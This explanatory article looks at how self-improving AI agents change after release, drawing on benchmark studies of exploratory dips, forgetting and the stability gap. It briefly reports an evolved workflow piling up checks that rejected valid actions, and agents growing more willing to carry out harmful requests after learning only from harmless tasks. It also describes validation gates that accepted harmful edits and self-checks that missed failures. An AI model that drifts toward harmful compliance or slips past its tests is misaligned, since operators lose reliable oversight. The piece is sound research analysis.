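# Telling exploratory dips from real degradation in deployed agents that improve themselves

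## What changes in a self-improving agent after release, and what counts as getting worse?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. It takes an action, such as running a search, sending a message or writing a line of code, then uses the result to choose the next one. Most software changes only when its makers release a new version, but a self-improving agent keeps changing after release because some process learns from the agent's results and alters its behaviour. Such agents already serve paying customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains the model in its coding tool on users' responses and can ship a new version every five hours.

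An agent that keeps changing will sometimes get worse. The decline may be a temporary result of trying something new or the start of lasting damage, and the agent's operators must decide whether to wait or restore an earlier version.

### The improvement loop

The agent works on tasks, and the system records transcripts, error messages and users' reactions. Some process, often a second language model, reads these records and proposes a change. A test compares the changed agent with the current one. If the change passes, it goes live and the loop starts again. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the steps after the tasks diagnose, propose, evaluate and integrate. *Position* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates working from changing more strictly. In its design, the agent cannot edit its tools and stored knowledge while it solves a task. Edits come in a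 separate phase, and a gate, which may be a set of automatic tests or a human reviewer, commits or rejects each one.

The survey grades systems on five levels, which differ in how much people take part. At level two, the system suggests changes and humans check and apply them. At level three, the system suggests, checks and applies changes on its own, following an improvement procedure that humans maintain. From level four, it can also rewrite that procedure.

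The test is a weak point of the loop. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran seven improvement methods more than a thousand times on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. On one benchmark of command-line work, the usual selection rules picked the better of two candidate changes about half the time, no better than chance. An agent's score varies from one attempt to the next, and most real improvements are smaller than that variation, so a loop that keeps whatever scored highest tends to keep changes that scored well by luck. In sixteen re-examined runs, the loop's own scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points, but careful re-testing put the real change between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2. The study involved no live users and kept the model fixed, so the result may not carry over to systems that retrain the model.

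### What can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the harness, which is everything around the model (prompts, memory, skills, tools and control code). Only lasting changes count as self-improvement. Scratch notes that the agent discards at the end of a task don't count, because they leave the agent unchanged for the next task.

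Further training changes the agent's weights. If users tend to keep a certain kind of code edit, training can make similar edits more likely. Ren and colleagues describe such updates as slow, costly and global. Because they are global, one update can change behaviour on tasks it was not meant to affect.

Prompts are the agent's standing instructions. GEPA, one of the methods listed in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), rewrites them based on earlier attempts. For example, it might add the line "ask for the order number first" to a customer-support agent's prompt.

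Memory holds notes from past tasks for use in later ones, and the notes can be wrong. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, read the memory of an agent that could act only through a web browser. They repeatedly found advice to use an API (a programming interface), which is sensible in general but was useless to this agent because it had no way to reach one.

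A skill is a written procedure for some type of job, and a tool is a function that the agent can run. For example, an agent that reads log files might acquire a tool that converts a new file format. Revising a skill can also make it worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite experts' skills without feedback. After thirty rounds, agents that used the rewritten skills scored 15 points lower on average on a benchmark of skills.

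Control code determines when to call the model, what to show it and when to stop. A new rule might force a coding agent to run the tests before it reports that a repair is finished. Two research systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Meta-Harness, edit this kind of code.

Developers have practical reasons to change the harness rather than the weights. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that this needs no retraining, works on models available only through a company's interface, and leaves text and code that people can read and compare across versions. It also makes it easier to roll back, which means returning live traffic to an earlier version of the agent. Memory is harder to roll back, because restoring last month's notes also discards whatever the agent has correctly learned since.

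### Three levels of exploration

An agent explores when it tries something other than the best option it knows, to find out whether the alternative is better. This lowers performance at first, and any improvement comes later.

At the smallest scale, exploration is an unusual action within a task. For example, a support agent that normally offers a replacement might offer a refund to see how the customer reacts. A bad guess affects only one conversation. Suppose the agent experiments in 5% of its conversations, and these succeed 60% of the time instead of the usual 80%. The overall success rate then stays one point lower for as long as the agent keeps experimenting.

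Giving users a trial version is riskier. Any flaw in that version affects every conversation with it, so particular customers bear the loss for days or weeks. The dip should end when the new version improves or the operators withdraw it.

The longest kind of exploration runs over many generations. Developers can keep several lines of versions going, and a version that scores below its parent may still be the ancestor of the best one. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* notes that a change need not help immediately. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea by taking existing agents and developing each of them further with the same process. The agent with the highest starting score did not improve the most on average in any of the four groups. A poor score in a line of versions is therefore weak evidence against the line. Developers can still take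 a low-scoring version out of use, because keeping it as a possible ancestor only requires storing it in an archive.

### Regression, dip, degradation and drift

The *reference version* is a frozen earlier version of the agent that operators keep to compare against and to roll back to. A *regression* is any measured fall in performance relative to the reference version, whatever the cause.

An *exploratory dip* is a regression that comes from trying something new, stays within set limits, and is later offset by recovery, gains or useful information. *Degradation* is a regression that persists or grows unless someone intervenes, or that does harm no later gain offsets. Almost any failure yields some useful information, so that criterion rules out little, and the definition of a dip is only as strict as the limits operators set beforehand.

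Whether an agent has got worse also depends on whether the measure is its average success or its success on each task. Wang and colleagues compared sixteen evolved agents with their starting versions on banking-support and coding benchmarks, running every task eight times. All sixteen solved some tasks that their starting versions hadn't, and stopped solving others. In one banking case, the average success rate rose by 5.2 points, but the new agent failed all eight attempts at ten tasks that the old one had completed at least once. Some of those losses are probably due to chance, because one success in eight attempts was enough to count a task as solved. Still, the new agent may well be worse for a customer with one of those ten problems.

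*World drift* is a change in users, tasks or tools that alters performance without any change to the agent itself. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that computes statistics from a cloud platform's logs and starts failing the day after an update renames a field. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes the same problem in skills that nobody has edited. The mix of tasks can drift too. Ye and colleagues tracked an agent with no memory and no learning through parts of a web-browsing benchmark in the standard order. Its success rate fell from about 75% to below 40% because the later tasks were harder, but on a company's dashboard the drop would look like severe degradation.

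### One curve, four explanations

A hypothetical support agent handles 200 conversations a week for an online shop. It resolved 80% of them last week and 75% this week. The drop has at least four possible explanations.

| Story | What happened | If operators wait | If they roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Nothing changed; the week was unlucky | The rate drifts back towards 80% | The rate drifts back anyway, and the rollback seems to have worked |
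| Exploration | A trial version asks more questions, and some customers give up while it learns which ones matter | The rate reaches 84% in week six | The rate returns to 80%, and the gain never comes |
| Damage | The agent stored a false note about refund deadlines and keeps repeating it | The rate stays at 75% or sinks further | The rate returns to 80%, provided the rollback covers the memory |
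| Changed world | The shop's order system renamed a field, and some lookups fail | The rate stays down until someone repairs the lookup | Nothing improves, since the old version looks for the old field too |

Noise can plausibly explain a drop in an agent's success rate. If each conversation independently has an 80% chance of success, random variation alone produces a fall of five points or more about one week in nine. Test results for real agents also vary between runs. Ye and colleagues ran an agent without memory three times on the same 180 tasks, and its best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points. With a learning memory, the gap grew to 7.8 points, because early luck affects what the agent stores and therefore what it does next.

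More traffic would help rule out chance, but not the other explanations. At 2,000 conversations a week, chance would almost never produce a five-point fall. Exploration, damage to the agent or a change in the world still could, and they call for different responses.

### Why one reading cannot settle it

Let *a(t)* be the live agent's success rate in week *t*, and *r(t)* the rate the reference version would have reached with the same week's customers. The dashboard shows *a*(1) = 80% and *a*(2) = 75%. The regression in week 2 is *r*(2) − *a*(2), not the five-point drop between weeks. If week 2's questions were harder and the reference version would also have managed only 75%, there is no regression. But if they were easier and it would have reached 85%, the regression is ten points, twice the drop on the dashboard. We can estimate *r*(2) only if the reference version also handles some of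 the same traffic, or at least the same kind of tasks.

Suppose someone does measure the loss, and it really is five points. In week two, that still doesn't show whether later gains will make up for it. The shop resolves ten fewer conversations a week, so a four-week dip loses forty. If the new version then settles at 84% against the old version's 80%, it resolves eight more a week and makes up the forty after five more weeks. It might instead climb back to 80% and stop there, never recovering the forty, though the trial may still have yielded a useful lesson. Or it might keep getting worse.

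Calling the agent healthy in week two is therefore a forecast, and it involves comparing the agent with one that nobody ran. If the operators roll the agent back in week three, they can't check the forecast, because they will never see how the agent would have performed in week ten. The live agent also serves its customers in only one order, and that order can affect whether its learning method looks sound or harmful. When Ye and colleagues gave a memory-based agent its tasks in the standard order, it scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory, a difference that could be chance. When they shuffled the same tasks, it scored 4.5 points lower.

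### The two errors

Operators can stop an agent that was learning something useful, or they can leave users with one that is failing.

Stopping too soon causes losses that don't appear on any chart. In the exploration story, a rollback in week two gives up eight resolved conversations a week for as long as the better version would have served, yet everyone involved is relieved to see the figure return to 80%. An operator who rolled back at every five-point fall would do so about six times a year even if the agent never changed. When Wang and colleagues replayed the decisions about which candidate versions to admit, stricter rules sometimes rejected useful ones. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 candidate skills and found that the best skill for each task beat what luck alone would explain by more than three points, so some of the candidates were real improvements.

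Waiting too long harms users, and the harm can grow because a wrong note in memory shapes later tasks, which may produce further wrong notes. The agent may also give no sign that anything is wrong. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, together with checks meant to detect when the programs' assumptions no longer held, and then altered the environment. In four of the five, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures. Yet most of these failures were easy to repair on request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in an arcade game and all 92 in two other kinds of task, without being told what had changed. When the researchers replayed whole deployments, a timely alarm recovered most of the lost value. Even a perfect repairer recovered almost none of it when repairs started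 only after the program's own checks detected a problem.

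## When does getting worse come before getting better?

Operators who leave a worse version running are betting that it will recover. Researchers have seen this happen in coding agents that rewrite their own programs and in neural networks that start to learn a new task. The coding agents are more like commercial products, but the evidence from neural networks is much stronger.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

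In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a system in which coding agents edit their own code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove that about a change to a real agent, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. Only the harness changes, and the language model stays fixed.

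The system keeps an archive of agent versions, starting with a simple one that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps.

1. *Choosing a parent.* The system draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children. If *α* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children, its weight in the draw is 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*). An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has five working children gets a weight of 0.045. A childless agent that solves only 20% gets 0.047, so the two have about the same chance.
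2. *Finding a fault.* A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. *Self-modification.* The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the result is a child.
4. *Staged testing.* The child tries ten tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140. Every child that runs and can edit code joins the archive, however low its score.

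After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks, while the original had solved 20.0%. In the line of descent between them, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, yet the line went on to produce an agent that beat all its predecessors.

The scores are out of date because the agents ran on a model from 2024. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that reached 78.3% on a 60-task version of the benchmark. The dips are still the clearest example of a self-improving agent getting worse before getting better.

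### What the archive contributes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with other rules for choosing the parent. They used SWE-bench and Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages.

| What each new version builds on | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, by weighted draw | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
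| The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The run that kept only the latest agent barely improved on its starting point. It always built on the newest working version, however badly that version scored, and couldn't return to an earlier one. Only 32.5% of its children could still edit code, compared with 51.3% when the system had an archive. This failure mainly supports being able to roll back. It doesn't prove that dips pay off, because the run accepted every dip.

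The run that always built on the highest scorer is a better test, because it never developed a version that had fallen behind. It finished ten points lower on SWE-bench and eight points lower on Polyglot. The gap may exist because low-scoring versions contain changes that help later. But the highest score may also be partly luck, as Zeng and colleagues found in other improvement loops, and repeatedly building on an agent that scored well by luck wastes effort. An archive helps in both cases, but only the first explanation involves getting worse before getting better.

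It is also unclear how much the results would vary across repeated runs. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the eight-point gap there is probably real. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the design so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The researchers tested it on coding, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots. When they removed the open-ended exploration that the archive allows, the system made "little to no progress". The benefit of exploration therefore isn't limited to coding agents, although this comparison doesn't separate useful low scorers from unlucky ones either.

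### The lines that never recovered

The dips at iterations 4 and 56 are both in the winning lineage. To find out how often a dip leads to improvement, we would have to count how many of the versions that scored below their parent had descendants that later outscored that parent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't report this count, but they promised to release the full family tree, so someone could calculate it.

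The reported figures suggest that many changes were dead ends. Nearly half of the generated agents, or about 39 in a run of 80, could no longer edit code. The system discarded them, and they left no descendants. A company that waited for its agent to recover after every bad change would often have been waiting on one that could no longer do its job. These failures are easy to catch, since ten test tasks are enough to expose them. It is harder to tell what became of the versions that still worked but scored a few points lower.

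Some of those versions may not have been worse. On 60 tasks, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of an agent's score is 5.2 points if it solves 20% of them and 6.5 points if it solves 50%. Testing parent and child on the same tasks removes part of this noise, but if their results differ on one task in five, the standard error of the difference is still √(0.2/60), or about 5.8 points.

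Suppose the rise from 20% to 50% came in ten steps, each a true gain of three points. With that much noise, about three of the ten children would score below their parents. The winning line could therefore have shown two dips even if no version was really worse than the one before.

Staged testing also makes it harder to compare the scores of parent and child agents. A parent may have taken the 200-task test while its child took only the first 60 tasks, and the two sets may not be equally hard. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a successor to the system, compares agents that attempted the same tasks to identify which changes their descendants inherit.

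### Does a version's score predict its descendants' scores?

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) studied whole family trees of agent versions in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, not just the line that led to the best one. They argue that a version's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be.

An agent's clade, a term from biology, is the agent together with all its descendants. Its *clade-metaproductivity* is the expected score of the best member of its clade when the search ends. In symbols, CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a′*)], where *a′* ranges over the final clade of agent *a*, *U*(*a′*) is the share of tasks that *a′* solves, and E averages over the ways the search might go.

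Nobody can observe this value while the search is still running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by dividing the number of tests that members of the clade have passed by the number they have taken. Suppose every agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 27, and its two descendants pass 24 and 21. Agent B passes only 21, but its two descendants pass 30 and 33. A's own score is higher, at 45% to B's 35%, but B's clade has a pooled pass rate of 47% to A's 40%, so the search is more likely to develop B's line.

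To check the idea, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found the best score among each version's descendants after each search had finished, then calculated how well different measures had predicted it. They left the branch containing the best descendant out of their own measure so that it wouldn't include the answer. In the table, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more test results.

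| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Own score, in SICA, which always builds on the best agent | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Pooled clade score, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.4 means a version's own score accounts for about a sixth of the variation in its best descendant's score. That fits what Wang, Wang and colleagues found when they developed existing agents further. But all the correlations are positive, so versions that scored worse had worse descendants on average. A dip in a version's score is therefore still a weak sign that its descendants will score worse.

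The comparison is limited because it excludes versions without descendants, including the lines that the search abandoned at once, and because each row comes from a different family tree. Noise also weakens any prediction based on one version's score, and pooling reduces noise by using more tests, so part of the advantage may have little to do with ancestry.

The main difficulty for operators is that a new version has no descendants, so its pooled score is just its own score. They can use the measure to show that an old dip led to improvement, but not to predict in week two whether a new one will.

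Starting from the same agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%. That is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be luck. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine used much less computing time, 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also found a false decline. Many agents passed their first ten tasks, and then their success rates dropped quickly as more results arrived. This happened because the system ran tests in parallel and easy tasks tended to finish first, not because the agents had changed. A company that counts only completed jobs could see the same pattern in the first days after a release.

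### The stability gap

Retraining a model's weights can cause a different kind of dip. When a neural network starts to learn a new task, its performance on older tasks can collapse within a few updates and then partly recover. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, named this the *stability gap*.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on Split-MiniImagenet, a set of pictures in 100 categories, divided into 20 tasks of five categories each. They trained it on one task after another, mixing new pictures with a small store of old ones. When they tested the network after every update, accuracy on an old task fell to an average low of 0.5%, while the final average across all tasks was 32.9%. Researchers had previously overlooked such drops because they usually tested only at the end of each task.

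The recovery was far from complete, and by the end accuracy on old tasks was on average 32.3 points lower than just after the network learned them. The same curve included both a temporary collapse and lasting forgetting.

De Lange and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting each update into a part that improves the new task and a part that protects the old ones. When a new task arrives, the stored old examples have almost no influence on the first updates, because the network already handles them about as well as it can. Those updates change the weights to suit the new task, and performance on the old tasks gets worse. As errors on the old examples grow, their influence increases and the network relearns them. On this account, recovery depends on keeping old examples in the training data, so an agent that retrains only on this week's feedback can't recover this way.

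The drop is larger when the tasks are less alike. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits and rotated the images further for each new task. When they increased the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees, the lowest accuracy on old tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. Average accuracy at the end of training fell by only 6.6 points, so testing only then would have missed most of the difference.

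Retraining on more old data does not remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found it even when the network retrained on all the data from every earlier task. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions. They ran four algorithms 50 times each on simple balancing problems. With every algorithm, performance on earlier tasks fell sharply after at least one task change, then recovered partly or fully.

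But the dip doesn't seem to be necessary for learning. Pusch and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the weights before and after training on a new task. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first task stayed nearly level along that line, so there was a route without a dip that ordinary training didn't follow. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes phasing in the new task gradually, which made the temporary drop substantially smaller. An operator who sees a dip after retraining can therefore try a slower changeover instead of waiting.

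### Lost and hidden knowledge in language models

Language models show the pattern too. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) describes models that received further training on medical text. Their medical scores fell during the first 5 billion tokens (pieces of words), then recovered and improved. The dip and the gain were both in the skill that the training was meant to improve. The cause is less clear than for image networks, and *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, calls the dip "theoretically underexplained".

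A model that gets worse may still have the knowledge but have stopped using it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates on a new one. When the researchers briefly retrained the model on the old task, accuracy returned to nearly 100% for versions of the model from those first 150 updates, and to 96% for versions from the end of training.

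A model can also regain lost knowledge without seeing any old examples. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model facts about two groups of invented people, then trained it only on facts about new people. When the new facts resembled those of the second group, recall of the first group collapsed. Without further training on the first group's facts, recall of them partly recovered, then declined slowly and permanently.

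Their explanation is that early training shifts the model's internal representations of all the facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old answers but leaves the differences between individual facts mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in the way, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to the representations of individual facts build up and cause the permanent loss.

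When the new facts resembled both groups, performance declined slowly and steadily instead of collapsing. The larger drop was therefore more reversible, and an operator who judged by size would have worried about the wrong model. It's uncertain how often this happens outside the laboratory. In a larger pretrained model, Palit and colleagues saw old facts return only when the new people's names gave no clue to the answers.

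A model does not always regain lost knowledge by itself, even when someone could restore it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the text they wrote and did not start again. Their ability to interpret text that used those rules lasted far longer, until a slow drift in the weights destroyed it too.

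The time until the models stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The time until they lost the underlying knowledge was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would double the first period and quadruple the second, giving developers longer to notice that the models have stopped using the rule before the knowledge is lost too. Until someone steps in, the lost behaviour still counts as degradation, even if the models still have the knowledge.

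### Who bears the dip

Users experience the dip even when recovery is certain. In *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, Choi (2026) updated small language models with changed facts every month for two years. One method made small monthly updates and retrained on the full history every six months. Its models recalled an average of 97.3% of the facts in the months with full retraining, and 86.8% midway between retrainings. A second method retrained on everything each month. It scored 4.9 points higher than the first method in month 23, but 13.1 points lower in month 24, just after the first method's full retraining.

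Choi then gave the rival more room to store what it learned. The two methods now tied on the final test, but the rival averaged about nine points better over the two years. Anyone who judged them by the last month alone would have missed the periodic method's worse performance, which users would have felt for most of those two years. The periodic method's real advantage was that its updates needed less than a third of the computing time.

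None of the self-modifying coding agents served real users. They ran in isolated sandboxes, where a bad version wastes computing time but harms no customers. A company could keep its best agent in service while the search explores lower-scoring versions in a sandbox, so these experiments give no reason to deploy those versions to customers.

That separation is harder when the agent learns from its users, as Cursor's coding tool does, because a new version has to go live before it can collect any responses. If that version is worse, the users it is learning from get worse results during the dip.

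## When does self-improvement do lasting damage?

Learning a new task can destroy an older skill when both depend on the same prompt, memory or weights. The stability gap is an example in networks whose weights change, but agents whose model stays fixed can forget too, and two studies from 2026 measured how much. Other studies found that agents can become more willing to carry out harmful requests even when every task they learn from is harmless. All of this work used benchmarks or simulations, with no real users.

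### One kind of task at a time

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* gave agents one kind of task at a time and measured how their performance on the other kinds changed. It kept the model fixed (Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash) and compared three ways of changing the harness. ReasoningBank writes a note after each task and shows the agent the stored note that best matches the next request. GEPA rewrites one section of the prompt, which the agent reads on every task. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, memory, skills and control code, but keeps only edits that raise the score on a validation test.

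The tasks came from three benchmarks. In BIRD, the agent answers questions by querying a database. In BFCL, it carries out a user's requests by calling functions, for example to book travel. In ScienceWorld, it does science experiments in a text-based simulator. The researchers arranged these tasks into four streams.

| What changes | Order of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Topic | Formula 1 database → programming community's database → medical database |
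| Workflow | Requests with a detail missing (BFCL-Miss) → complete requests (BFCL-Base) |
| Domain | ScienceWorld → BFCL-Base → Formula 1 database |
| All three | Programming community's database → Formula 1 database → BFCL-Miss → BFCL-Base |

Each kind of task came in a block of 50. The agent found out whether it had succeeded at each task but was not told when a new block began. After every block, the researchers froze the agent and tested it on 50 held-out tasks of each kind in the stream (90 for ScienceWorld), running each task eight times.

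For one kind of task, let *A*(*t*) be the agent's accuracy on the held-out tasks after *t* training tasks. The block for that kind of task runs from position *b* to position *e*, and the stream ends at *T*. The study uses three measures.

- *Plasticity* is the gain by the end of the task's own block: *P* = *A*(*e*) − *A*(0).
- *Interference* is the loss before that block begins. *I* is the average of max(0, *A*(0) − *A*(*t*)) over the checkpoints up to *b*.
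- *Forgetting* is the loss after the block ends: *F* = max(0, *A*(*e*) − *A*(*T*)).

Adding average interference to average forgetting gives the total loss outside a task's own block. The table shows averages over the four streams, in percentage points.

| Method | Gain in own block | Loss outside it | Final score compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | +3.7 |
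| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | +1.4 |

All three methods improved the agent on average. GEPA learned the most and lost the most, which fits the study's main conclusion that methods gain plasticity at the expense of stability. The trade-off isn't exact, because Meta-Harness learned less than ReasoningBank but lost slightly more.

Some of the smaller losses may be noise. The formulas for interference and forgetting include only drops in score, so random variation can only push them up. With each score based on 400 attempts, an agent that never changed could show about a point of forgetting.

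### A skill gained and then lost

The largest loss under GEPA was in the workflow stream. In BFCL-Miss, a user might request a flight to Rome without giving a date, and the agent should ask for it. In BFCL-Base, the request already includes the date, and an unnecessary question counts against the agent.

The agent's initial accuracy on BFCL-Miss was 53.8%. It usually guessed the missing detail and asked for it in only a few percent of cases. During the BFCL-Miss block, GEPA rewrote the prompt to favour asking. The agent then asked in 29.8% of test attempts, and its accuracy rose 15.5 points to 69.3%.

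The next 50 tasks were all complete requests. GEPA rewrote the prompt again, this time instructing the agent to call functions without asking. On BFCL-Miss, the agent asked in only 11.2% of attempts, and accuracy fell by 13 points to 56.3%. In the study's terms, plasticity was 15.5 and forgetting was 13.

The overall average hides most of this. By the end, the agent had gained 6.5 points on complete requests and was still 2.5 points above its starting score on incomplete ones, so the average showed a gain of 4.5. The agent had not regressed compared with the version from before the stream, but it had lost most of a useful skill since the halfway point. A company that keeps only its launch version for comparison would miss that loss.

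### Other ways to lose a skill

GEPA also damaged skills by shortening the prompt. In the longest stream, it had built up seven sections of database advice by the time the BFCL tasks arrived. It then condensed them from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and by the end of the stream the agent had lost its four-point gain on the Formula 1 database.

An update can even harm tasks that the agent has not seen yet. After the two database blocks in that stream, GEPA's prompt included instructions to inspect files and look things up before acting. On BFCL-Miss, these instructions led the agent to search when it should have asked the user, and accuracy fell 6.8 points below the starting score before the agent had trained on any BFCL tasks.

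ReasoningBank doesn't overwrite its notes, but the agent can stop receiving the right ones. Incomplete requests (BFCL-Miss) are worded almost identically to complete ones (BFCL-Base), and by the study's similarity measure they were as close to complete requests as to each other. After the second block of the workflow stream, the agent received a note from the wrong kind of task in 52% of BFCL-Miss attempts. Its accuracy on BFCL-Miss fell by eight points, although the notes that had helped it were still stored.

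Training on new tasks didn't always make the agent forget old ones. When the tasks had little in common, as in the domain stream, GEPA added new sections to its prompt and kept all six sections on ScienceWorld word for word. The agent's ScienceWorld score even rose from 4.7 to 7.5 points above its starting level while it trained on other tasks.

### How a harmful edit can pass its test

Meta-Harness tests each edit before accepting it, but it produced a loss almost as large as GEPA's. During the BFCL-Miss block of the longest stream, it wrote a rule against guessing missing details into its prompt, memory and skill files. The agent then asked for the missing detail in 60.8% of attempts, and its accuracy rose by 13.8 points.

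Halfway through the following block, Meta-Harness proposed replacing the text in all three places with instructions to act immediately. The validation test used only tasks from the current block, in which every request was complete. The edit raised the score on those tasks, so Meta-Harness accepted it. The rate of asking on BFCL-Miss fell to 8.5%, and accuracy dropped by 10.2 points.

The test worked as designed, but it contained no tasks that needed the old rule. It still prevented some damage by rejecting at least half of the proposed edits. Removing it raised the average loss outside a task's own block from 0.3 to 3.1 points in the topic stream and from 0.5 to 5.5 in the workflow stream. The test might have caught the harmful edit if it had included some earlier tasks, though the researchers did not try this.

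### Erosion in workflows, skills, weights and memory

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines four parts of an agent for the same problem. It defines *capability erosion* as a rise in errors on earlier tasks when an agent adapts to new ones.

Their explanation starts with an agent that already does as well as it can on the old tasks. Imagine its settings as a point at the bottom of a valley, where height stands for errors on those tasks. The new task pushes the agent in some direction. If the valley is nearly flat that way, the old skills survive, but if it rises steeply, errors increase. For a small update,

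increase in old-task error ≈ (*η*²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*

Here *g* is the slope of the new task's error, which sets the direction of the update, and *η* is the step size. *H* describes how sharply the valley curves in each direction. Suppose *g* has length 1 and *η* is 0.1. Old-task error then rises by 0.05 in a direction with curvature 10, but by only 0.0005 in a direction with curvature 0.1. The damage from an update therefore depends heavily on its direction, and it quadruples when the step size doubles.

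The formula applies to weights, which can change by tiny amounts. A prompt or skill file has no slope or curvature in this sense, so the argument is an analogy for those parts of an agent.

Capability-Preserving Evolution protects old skills by penalising changes to whatever supported them. It minimises *L*(*R*) + *λΩ*, where *R* is the agent's new state, *L*(*R*) is its error on the new task, *Ω* measures how far *R* departs from what worked before, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A larger *λ* protects old skills better but makes the agent less able to learn new ones.

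The penalty takes a different form in each part of the agent. For workflows, the method restates the original's goals and output rules to the model that rewrites them. For skills, it merges similar entries before deleting any. For weights, it resists changes to those that mattered most for earlier tasks. For memory, it protects notes that have repeatedly proved useful.

| Part of the agent | Old skill | Ordinary method | Protective method |
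|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer-service tasks | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills (GPT-5 nano) | Algebra | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Weights (Qwen3-0.6B) | Anatomy questions | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Memory (average of two models) | Three areas of mathematics | 81.6% | 83.3% |

The most dramatic-looking result, for workflows, compares two final scores and doesn't measure a fall. Yu and colleagues built a workflow on simple airline, retail and telecom tasks, then developed it further on complex ones with each method. It finished at 41.8% with one method and 52.8% with the other. The paper's tables don't include the original workflow's score, so the 11-point difference shows only which method finished ahead.

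That difference is also less certain than it looks because it comes from only 14 simple airline tasks, 30 retail tasks and 24 telecom tasks. The percentages correspond to 27 successes out of 68 with the ordinary method and 35 with the protective one. A gap of eight tasks could be luck, although the protective method also finished ahead with a second model, GPT-5 nano.

Judging by the workflows, the damage may come from accumulated checks. Failures on complex tasks led the ordinary method to keep adding checks, and the growing workflow began to reject valid but slightly unusual actions. The protective method kept the workflow shorter and scored higher on the complex tasks (33.4% against 23.9% with GPT-5.1), so protecting old skills did not hinder learning here.

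In the memory experiment, agents first built up notes on three areas of mathematics and solved 83.9% of held-out problems in those areas. They solved 81.6% after the ordinary method updated the notes for geometry, and 83.3% after the protective method did. The ordinary method's loss was small, about 28 answers out of 1,200, and may be partly due to chance.

The evidence for severe forgetting in agents therefore comes mostly from tasks that need opposite behaviour, such as asking in one task and not asking in another. When the new tasks were different but not opposed, the measured losses were often only a few points.

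### Losing safe behaviour

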